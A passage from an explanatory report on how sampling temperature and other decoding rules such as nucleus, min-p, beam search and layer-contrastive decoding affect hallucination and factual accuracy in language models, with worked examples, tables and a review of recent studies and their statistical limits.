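The model divides each token's score by the temperature. The scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the birthday example become 4, 2 and 0 at a temperature of 0.5, and 1, 0.5 and 0 at a temperature of 2.

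| Temperature | March | June | October | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.02 |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows. A detector that flags any answer scoring above 0.6 would pass the answer at a temperature of 0.5 and flag it at the other two, so a threshold chosen at one temperature can't be reused at another.

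At T=0 the model always picks the most probable token, so all ten answers are the same and every question has an entropy of zero, whether or not the answer is correct. At very high temperatures the token probabilities become nearly equal, and even a well-known fact comes out in several versions. This harmless variation hides the differences that the detector is meant to measure. A useful temperature must lie somewhere in between, and Farquhar and colleagues reported that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

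Pawar and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 and found no single best setting. On AmbigQA, the average AUROC of their combined detectors was highest at a temperature of 0.5 (0.700) and fell to 0.461, worse than guessing, at 1.2. On HotpotQA, it was 0.634 at 0.5 and highest at 1.2 (0.706).

More varied answers could plausibly explain why detection improved on HotpotQA as the temperature rose, since the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 89% to 79%. But on AmbigQA, detection was best at the temperature where the answers varied least. Extra variety there may mostly reflect that each question has several correct answers. With about 200 questions per dataset, the improvement on HotpotQA could be due to chance, but the decline on AmbigQA is probably too large for that. These figures are for detectors that also use token probabilities,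 so they don't show the best temperature for semantic entropy alone. They do suggest that anyone using such a detector should tune the temperature on questions like those it will be used on.

The token probabilities that some detectors use may also not reflect the sampling temperature. Many companies provide these probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities, through an API, the interface by which other programs use a model. According to Moslonka and colleagues, the OpenAI API and vLLM, a popular program for running open models, typically calculate them from the raw scores, as if the temperature were 1. If a user samples at 0.5 in the birthday example, the model picks March 87% of the time, but the reported probability is 67%.

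The user's choice of temperature does not rescale the reported probabilities, which is convenient for single-answer token entropy. Temperature can still affect the score indirectly, because a different token early in the answer changes the probabilities of every token after it. The weighted version of semantic entropy has a mismatch, because the answers are sampled at the user's temperature but weighted by probabilities that ignore it. Counting the answers instead of weighting them avoids this problem.

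A program could also convert the reported values by dividing each log-probability by the temperature and rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. This works when there are only three months to choose from, but an exact conversion for a real model needs the probability of every token in its vocabulary. The OpenAI API offered at most 20 per position when Moslonka and colleagues wrote, and Pawar and colleagues received only one from GPT-5.4.

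## How temperature changes factual accuracy

People who use language models for factual work often set the temperature to zero, assuming that the model's most probable answer is true. A low temperature keeps the model from giving a worse answer when that assumption is right, but makes it repeat the same mistake when the most probable answer is false. Most experiments find that temperature changes accuracy by only a few percentage points in either direction, and many of those experiments are too small to measure a change of that size.

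### When the top answer is right, and when it is wrong

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, give the standard formula. If *z*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is:

- *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here exp means *e* raised to a power, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. At *T*=0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs choose the most probable token instead.

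In the birthday example, March, June and October had scores of 2, 1 and 0. Dividing these by *T*=0.5 and taking exponentials gives 54.60, 7.39 and 1, so March has a probability of 54.60/62.99, or 87%. Lowering the temperature makes a correct answer more likely only if the true month is March.

| Temperature | Chance of a right answer if the true month is March | Chance of a right answer if the true month is June |
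|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% |

If the person was born in March, every rise in temperature makes the model less accurate. If the person was born in June, greedy decoding is always wrong because it picks March, and a higher temperature helps a little. But temperature divides all the scores by the same positive number, so March stays more likely than June at every temperature. The extra right answers come from randomness, which also raises the chance of October from 2% at *T*=0.5 to 19% at *T*=2. At very high temperatures, each month's probability approaches one third, the same as a blind guess.

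Suppose a model answers many questions with these scores, and the true answer always ranks first or second. If the true answer ranks first in 80% of them, greedy decoding gets 80% right and sampling at *T*=1 gets 58%. If it ranks first in only 30%, greedy decoding gets 30% right and sampling gets 37%. The two methods are equally accurate when it ranks first in about 42%. So greedy decoding should be more accurate on questions the model mostly knows, and may be less accurate on questions it mostly gets wrong.

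Sampling rarely corrects a confident error, though. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took confident hallucinations from a Mistral and a Qwen model and sampled ten new answers to each question. At temperatures up to 0.5, more than 80% of the answers repeated the same false name or item. At 0.7 the share was 68% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen, and the correct answer appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. At 1.0 the models repeated the false answer less often, but their other answers were incoherent rather than correct. The study chose errors that the models were already confident about, so some of this persistence is expected.

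A low temperature can also make errors look more certain than they are. *HACK* (2025) measured certainty in Mistral models by semantic entropy and found more hallucinations that looked certain at *T*=0.5 than at *T*=1, as the formula predicts.

### Small risks in a long answer

Sampling one wrong token can change a date or a name, and a long answer has many places where that can happen. Suppose an answer contains 50 tokens that carry facts, and at each one the right token leads its only rival by a comfortable 5 points.

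| Temperature | Chance of a slip at one token | Chance of at least one slip in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 83% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 98% |

A small chance of sampling a wrong token at each step hardly matters in a one-word answer, but it can introduce errors over a page of text. High temperatures increase this risk because they make unlikely tokens more probable, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Top-p sampling limits the risk by excluding the least likely ones.

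The percentages in the table are useful as a warning but not as a forecast, because the calculation treats each slip as independent and real slips aren't. Freeman and colleagues point out that a model that misreads the request at the start may get every later item in a list wrong, while one correct early step can keep many later items right.

Freeman and colleagues at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company, do not count lowering the temperature as a way to reduce hallucination. They argue that it makes answers more repeatable but can't supply an association the model never learned or correct one it learned wrongly.

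### Roig's sweep of 35 models

The largest test of temperature is part of Roig's RIKER study, in which open-weight models answered questions about documents written from a database. He tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, running each one eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). He then recorded which temperature did best for each combination.

| Measure | *T*=0 best | A higher temperature best |
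|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Combining several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for the majority of models. The evidence for this is weak, because a higher temperature produced less fabrication than *T*=0 in only 48 of 90 cases, which is close to an even split. *T*=0 had the lowest fabrication rate in the other 42 cases (47%). If temperature made no difference, *T*=0 would have the lowest rate only about a quarter of the time, since it was compared with three other settings. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half the cases and fell steadily in the other half, *T*=0 would have the lowest rate half the time. The observed 47% looks much more like the second pattern,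 so the result gives no general reason to prefer a higher or lower temperature.

The size of the differences matters more than the number of wins. With 32,000 tokens of documents, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. With 200,000 tokens, most gaps were smaller. The best and worst models were more than 70 points apart, so choosing a better model matters far more than tuning the temperature.

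Some models were exceptions. At 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy varied with temperature by 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The largest gaps were on questions that required combining documents, where accuracy varied by 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B at 32,000 tokens and 11.9 points for GLM 4.6 at 128,000. DeepSeek V3.1's results were consistent with the conventional advice, as its fabrication rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 7.7% at *T*=0 to 9.8% at *T*=1.

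Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of four averages, so noise would make it greater than zero even if temperature had no effect. Roig compares it with the difference between two makes of chip at the same temperature, which was under one point of overall accuracy for all six models he lists. The temperature gap was 1.3 to 9.4 times as large. Chance alone would make it about 1.8 times as large, because four averages usually spread further apart than two. The ratio was well above 1.8 for five of the six models, which is fair evidence that temperature has a real but small effect on overall accuracy.

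Evidence that temperature affects fabrication is weaker. Qwen3 235B's fabrication rate differed by 2.4 points between two identical servers, both running at *T*=0, so a two-point change between temperatures could easily be noise for that model.

### Endless repetition at temperature zero

Roig found that temperature had a much clearer effect on a different failure, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches the limit on answer length. He counted the answers that the limit cut off.

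| Model and document length | *T*=0 | *T*=0.4 | *T*=0.7 | *T*=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

For GLM 4.7, loops were 48 times as common at *T*=0 as at *T*=1. This was the largest ratio of any model, mainly because GLM 4.7 had almost no loops at *T*=1. Its loop rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points between the two temperatures. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 12 percentage points, although loops were only about 7 times as common at *T*=0. In eight of the ten models with a noticeable looping problem, the rate fell with every increase in temperature. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no loops at any temperature.

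Greedy decoding may explain the looping. Once repeating a phrase becomes the most probable continuation, the program picks it every time, and each repetition can make the next one more probable. Sampling occasionally picks another token and breaks the loop. A looping answer is useless to the reader, though it isn't a hallucination. For long documents, Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise, which seems sensible for models like these.

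### Smaller sweeps

Two smaller studies from 2026 also found little consistent effect. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) tested four older 7-billion-parameter models on medical and health questions at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They broke each answer and its reference answer into simple statements of the form "A is related to B", then scored from 0 to 1 how closely the two sets matched.

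Most models' scores stayed within 0.01 or 0.02 across the whole temperature range. On the consumer health questions, Gemma-7B scored 0.689 at *T*=0 and 0.693 at *T*=1, with its best score, 0.706, at 0.3. Falcon-7B's score, however, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on the same questions and from 0.45 to 0.39 on questions from biomedical research. The other three models were instruction-tuned, while Arumugam and colleagues included Falcon as a baseline. Tuning may have concentrated the other models' probability on fewer next tokens, which would reduce the effect of a higher temperature, but the study did not test this. Its score measures similarity to a reference answer, so a drop could reflect missing information as well as false statements.

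In *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026), a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, rewrote 25 invented résumés to suit job adverts. The adverts listed skills the candidates lacked, so adding those skills would make the résumés a better match. A program counted the additions it could identify as false, such as a cloud service that was not in the original résumé's entry for that job.

| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no safeguards | Standard deviation | Errors per résumé, with safeguards |
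|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 3.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 2.89 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 2.91 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 3.63 | 0.24 |

Without safeguards, average errors fell from 2.48 to 1.80 as the temperature rose, but this drop could be due to chance. The résumés differed so much from one another that the standard deviations are larger than the averages. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the drop of 0.68 is smaller than its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), which is about 1.1.

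With safeguards, including explicit instructions not to invent anything, errors doubled from 0.12 per résumé at *T*=0 to 0.24 at *T*=1, or from three to six across all 25 résumés. Indukuri and Agrawal are most interested in cases where the model added a technology to a job that ended before the technology existed, which rose from one to four. At *T*=1, for example, the model added experience with "vector databases for semantic search" to a bank analyst job that ended in 2019, which it had not done at *T*=0. They suggest that models follow instructions less reliably at higher temperatures. This is plausible, but three extra cases are too few to establish it.

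### Temperatures above 1

Roig and the two smaller studies tested temperatures up to 1.0. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, went up to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. They tested five models on three sets of short factual questions, sampling ten answers to each question at each temperature. Accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, for every model on every set. The small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost less.

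However, for each model and dataset, Fastowski and colleagues used 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at *T*=0, so accuracy started at 100% and could not rise. In the birthday example, they kept the cases where March was true and dropped those where June was. The result shows how easily randomness turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but not whether a model's accuracy over all questions would fall by as much.

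A question's "breaking temperature" is the first setting at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right. If the correct answer, March, has a score of 2 and the other two options have scores of 1 and 0, the probability of March drops below half at a temperature of about 2.08. A model's uncertainty at *T*=0 predicted the breaking temperature only loosely, with an average correlation of −0.48. Accuracy was more robust to temperature for numerical facts than for other kinds.

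Fastowski and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Renze and Guven, which found no significant change in problem-solving accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1.6. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Renze and Guven studied a different kind of task, and Fastowski and colleagues left out every question that randomness could have helped the model answer correctly.

At high enough temperatures, the text itself breaks down. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a model's product choices to estimate demand for nappies, with 1,000 runs at each temperature, and found that responses became erratic and nonsensical above 1.8. The study used one model and one kind of prompt, so the limit will differ for other models and prompts, but nobody has shown a factual benefit from temperatures that high.

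### Models that ignore the setting

Users of many recent models can't change the temperature. *HalluHard*, run in early 2026, set most models to 0, but the GPT models offered no temperature setting. It left Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 because Google strongly recommends it, warning that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Roig found similar loops in open models. In a separate check, *HalluHard* found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination rates.

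Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from some of its models. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts temperature or top-p, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter describes the same change for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. A request that includes a temperature still succeeds, but the value has no effect.

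Someone who requested five different temperatures for Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter would get five sets of answers from the same setting, and might mistakenly report that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on temperature. Before trusting a result that shows no effect, a reader should check that the model ran at the requested temperatures. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because whoever runs them controls the sampling.

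### How to read a temperature sweep

Suppose a model hallucinates on 7% of questions at one temperature and 5% at another. Whether that difference means anything depends on the number of questions. A standard formula gives the number needed at each setting when the two settings use separate samples of questions:

- *n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. With rates of 0.07 and 0.05, the part in square brackets is 0.0651 + 0.0475 = 0.1126 and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives about 2,200 questions per setting. Telling 7% from 6% would take about 9,500, and telling 50% from 48% about 9,800. Few sweeps use nearly that many questions, so "no significant effect" often means only that the test had too few to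 detect a small effect.

Asking the same questions at both temperatures can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose 1,000 questions produce 70 errors at *T*=1 and 50 at *T*=0, and 45 of the questions are answered wrongly at both. The comparison then depends on the 30 questions answered wrongly at only one temperature, 25 at *T*=1 and 5 at *T*=0. A split that uneven is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the two sets of answers were treated as separate samples, the same results would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

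With that much overlap, about 590 questions asked at both temperatures would be as informative as 2,200 separate questions at each. If the errors at the two temperatures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of questions needed per setting. Readers cannot tell which case applies when a study reports only the total for each temperature, even if it used the same questions at both.

Repeating each question averages out the randomness in sampling the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. If a set of 500 questions happens to be unusually easy, it is just as easy in all eight runs, so eight runs of 500 questions are not equivalent to one run of 4,000 different questions.

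Even greedy decoding (*T*=0) varies a little from run to run. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated questions this way and found that in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, one of two runs gave a right answer and the other a wrong one. They attribute this to the software and hardware that run the models. A tester who assumes that *T*=0 always gives the same result, and so runs it only once, could mistake this variation for an effect of temperature.

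Choosing the temperature that scored best adds a further upward bias to its measured accuracy, because the highest score is usually partly due to chance. Choosing the temperature on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another removes this bias.

### What single runs miss

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests models repeatedly on easy questions. Eighteen models each answered 544 prompts six times at their default settings. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Some involve counting objects in a picture, and others involve following a simple rule.

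Kelly and colleagues use the six runs to estimate how often a model would succeed over four tries. If five of the six answers to a prompt are right, single-try accuracy is 83%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers exclude the wrong one, so the chance of four right answers is 33%. The strictest score requires four right answers to each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in total.

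| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

On a single run, the two GPT models perform almost the same. Over four tries, Sol gets slightly more prompts right at least once, but Astra is more consistent. Astra's first three scores are nearly equal, which means it gets almost every prompt either always right or always wrong. Flash-Lite is much less consistent, and gets nearly a third of the prompts right on some tries and wrong on others. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score comes from prompts that a model never gets right, and half from prompts that it gets right only sometimes.

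Astra's results also show why multiplying small risks can mislead. If each try had an independent 2.2% chance of failure, Astra would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its failures were concentrated in a few prompts.

Astra failed about one in 45 individual tries but roughly one in thirteen families, because a single mistake in 16 tries counts as failure for the whole family. This stricter score is easy to misread as the failure rate on individual tries. For example, Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, told readers that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong.

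Kelly and colleagues did not vary the temperature, and their exam does not measure hallucination directly. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. They also picked prompts that had caused at least one failure in a group of earlier models, so the error rates are higher than for easy questions in general. The run-to-run differences still matter for comparing temperatures, because a single run can't distinguish a prompt that the model always fails from one that it fails occasionally.

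Sampling repeatedly with the same wording also misses some failures. Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and took five samples of each wording at *T*=0.7. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset. The chance of getting all five attempts right was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. For many models, how a user phrases a question may matter more than whether the temperature is 0 or 0.7.

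## Other ways of choosing tokens and their effect on facts

Temperature changes how likely each token is, but it never rules one out. Other decoding rules discard unlikely tokens, compare whole sequences, or adjust the probabilities using the model's internal workings. These rules can prevent some errors that come from random sampling, but there is much less evidence that they can correct something a model has learned wrongly.

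### Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling

At any point in a text, tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but together they can hold a sizeable share of the probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call these tokens the "unreliable tail" and blame them for the incoherent text that unrestricted sampling produces. Three common rules cut the tail off:

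- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a chosen fraction as probable as the top one.

The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% and samples from them. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives a model's probabilities for the next word in two unfinished sentences. The first defines a rainbow and stops at "dispersion of", where one word has almost all the probability. The second comes from a fantasy story and stops at "The battle that ensued", where the probability is spread across more words.

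| Rainbow sentence | Probability | Battle sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | 98.3% | was | 70.3% |
| sunlight | 1.3% | lasted | 9.5% |
| water | 0.1% | between | 6.2% |
| sunshine | 0.1% | left | 4.5% |
| a | 0.05% | would | 3.2% |
| moisture | 0.05% | seemed | 0.5% |

With typical settings for nucleus and min-p, and *k* set to 4, the rules keep these words:

| Rule | Rainbow sentence | Battle sentence |
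|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 4 | light, sunlight, water, sunshine | was, lasted, between, left |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | light | was, lasted, between, left |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | light | was, lasted |

Top-k keeps four words however the probabilities are distributed. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their combined probability passes 90%, which takes only "light" in the first sentence but four words in the second. Min-p uses a cutoff of one tenth of the top word's probability, which is 9.8% in the first sentence and 7.0% in the second.

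Nucleus and min-p differ more at high temperatures. At *T*=3, the probability of "light" falls to 34%, and all six listed words add up to only 54%. Nucleus sampling must keep many more words to reach 90%, so "light" has a 38% chance. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which gives "light" an 81% chance. These percentages hold if the program applies the temperature before it discards tokens. If it discarded tokens first, nucleus sampling would keep only "light" at any temperature.

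None of these rules changes how the tokens rank by probability. In the birthday example, where March, June and October have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, nucleus sampling at 0.9 drops October, so it can never give the right month for somebody born then. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has some chance of coming next in real text. But real text includes false sentences, so this doesn't guarantee that the generated text is true.

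Tests of min-p have measured problem-solving more than hallucination. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, Nguyen and colleagues found that Mistral 7B scored 26.3% with min-p at *T*=2 and 6.5% with nucleus sampling. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so min-p preserved little beyond the model's ability to name an option. At *T*=0.7, both methods scored about 29%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, tested nine small open models on school maths problems, using 31 temperatures and six settings for each of the three rules. Min-p had no consistent advantage when each rule received the same amount of tuning.

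### Beam search and the most probable text

Taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable text. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts at once, extends each of them, and retains the ones with the highest total score:

- score = Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

Every extra token lowers this total, which favours short texts. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), programs can compensate by dividing the total by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1.

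Suppose that in the birthday example the most likely day after "March" is the 3rd, with a probability of only 10%, while the 12th has a probability of 60% after "June". Greedy decoding writes "March 3", which has a probability of 0.67 × 0.10, or 6.7%. Beam search with a width of two keeps both months for another step and finds "June 12", which has a probability of 0.24 × 0.60, or 14.4%.

Beam search has corrected an error if the person was born on 12 June, but it finds that date just as efficiently when the date is a mistake that many websites repeat. Lamba and colleagues warn that it can entrench false statements this way. The probability of a sentence depends on what the model learned to expect in text, so a popular error can be more probable than a well-documented fact. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that used greedy decoding and dated the signing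 of the US Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776, when the correct answer was 2 August.

In open-ended writing, the most probable text can also be useless. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns. With a beam width of 32, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With a beam width of 64 or more, it stopped without writing anything. They also found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable.

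Beam search does better when the prompt contains the evidence. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compares decoding rules for four models on two sets of texts, using an automatic score for agreement with the source. Beam search scored highest in all eight combinations of model and text set, and greedy decoding beat random sampling by 7 to 40 points. Beam search led greedy decoding by 3 to 9 points for the older models, BART and GPT-J, but by only 0.7 to 2.5 points for a LLaMA and a DeepSeek model. In summarisation, high-probability text is therefore often supported by the source, though a summary that copied its source would also score well.

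*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search, so few chatbot users will encounter it.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early on. Their example is the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". The first four words commit the model to nothing false, but after them only a few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers *p* as the sentence goes on:

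- *p*ₜ = max(ω, *p* × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, λ is a decay factor below 1, and ω is a lower bound on *p* that keeps some variety. At the start of each new sentence, *p* returns to its original value. With *p*=0.9, λ=0.9 and ω=0.3, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, 0.35 for the tenth, and 0.3 from the twelfth on. At 0.3, a top token with a probability of at least 30% is always chosen, so the end of a long sentence is close to greedy decoding.

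Lee and colleagues had a 1.3-billion-parameter model continue short prompts. They counted a name or other specific item as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The table shows the effect of adding the method's three parts one at a time. Diversity measures how many different four-word sequences appear across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Decoding rule | Wrong names | Repetition | Diversity |
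|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Nucleus with decay | 41.1% | 30.7% | 0.43 |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 |
| Decay, reset and lower bound | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

The decay accounts for all of the reduction in errors, while the reset and lower bound restore variety but slightly increase errors. The full method still made slightly more errors than greedy decoding, but it avoided most of the repetition. A lower fixed *p* would also reduce errors, but Lee and colleagues found that it gave less variety for the same error rate.

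The measure is rough because, as with FActScore, a true detail counts as an error if Wikipedia omits it. On 200 continuations, it agreed fairly well with an expert's judgement (a correlation of −0.77, negative because text with more errors was judged less factual). The models were built to continue text, not to answer questions, and there is little evidence on whether the method helps current chatbots, which make far fewer errors of this kind.

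### Contrasting layers

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, can change which token comes first. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can convert the output of an earlier layer into token probabilities as if it were the last. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is probable at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later ones. DoLa rewards tokens whose probability has grown:

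- score(*x*) = log [*q*_final(*x*) / *q*_early(*x*)]

It applies this only to tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top token's, and excludes the rest. For each new token, it picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's.

Suppose the final layer gives Seattle a probability of 50% and Olympia 40%, while the early layer gave them 50% and 5%. The ratio of final to early probability is 1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, so after rescaling Seattle has a probability of 11% and Olympia 89%. Without the cut-off, a nonsense token that rose from 0.001% to 0.1% would have a ratio of 100 and rank above both cities. The cut-off excludes it because its final probability is below the 5% needed here.

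Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models from 2023, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose by 12 to 17 points, partly because the models answered more questions. The 33-billion-parameter model output "I have no comment" for 38% of the questions without DoLa and 8% with it. Because that reply counts as truthful, the share of untruthful replies rose from 37.5% to 43.6%, even though the answers the model attempted became more accurate.

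*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the multiple-choice part of the test on ten models and corrected a scoring flaw. The original calculation had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without rescaling them, which could favour answers of a particular length. The correction cut LLaMA 7B's gain on the second measure below from 23 points to 11. Most of the other models gained nothing from DoLa.

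| Model | True answer ranked first, without DoLa | With DoLa | Probability on true answers, without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 32% | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 63% | 46% |

Da Silva and colleagues found a likely reason in how the probabilities developed inside the models. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an early one did little to separate them. Huang (2026) similarly notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a rising probability may mean the model is becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

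There are few tests of DoLa on current models. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) and *Listen to the Layers* (2026) both test it, but only as a baseline for a rival method, and on open models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Outsiders can't run DoLa on closed models because it needs the output of their intermediate layers.

A similar method, context-aware decoding, compares the model's probabilities with and without a supplied document and favours tokens that the document makes more likely. Huang notes that if the document contains a wrong date, the method can make the answer more faithful to the document but less factual.

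### Early mistakes that snowball

A wrong first word can lead a model into further false statements. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this with three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

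ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem. In one case, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 equals 9,677 (it equals 9,685). Asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no. Overall, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as wrong when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%, so missing knowledge alone evidently does not explain these errors.

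Raising the temperature hardly helped. GPT-4's average error rate was 83% at *T*=0 and about 82% at 0.6 and 0.9, while ChatGPT's fell from 60% to about 58%. Zhang and colleagues argue that top-k and nucleus sampling can't help either, because they only narrow the choice of first word. Beam search might help, since it could keep a text that starts differently until the reasoning that follows makes it more probable, but they could not test this because OpenAI's API did not offer beam search.

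The error rates overstate how often the models failed at such tasks. Every question within a set had the same correct answer, so a tendency to answer "No" to questions about primes would produce errors throughout that set. The more useful result is that average errors fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4 when the prompt asked the models to think step by step, which put the reasoning before the answer. Current reasoning models usually reason first, so they would probably make far fewer errors on these questions.

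The underlying problem can still occur within step-by-step reasoning. In nearly all of GPT-4's remaining errors, the reasoning contained a false claim that the model could reject when it was presented separately. The wrong references that GPT-5.2 repeated in *HalluHard* conversations may be a recent example of this problem.

### Trading repetition for invention

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models write when they run out of facts. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The model could fill the other places by repeating colours or inventing them. The researchers used 95 such questions and labelled each item as correct, repeated or hallucinated.

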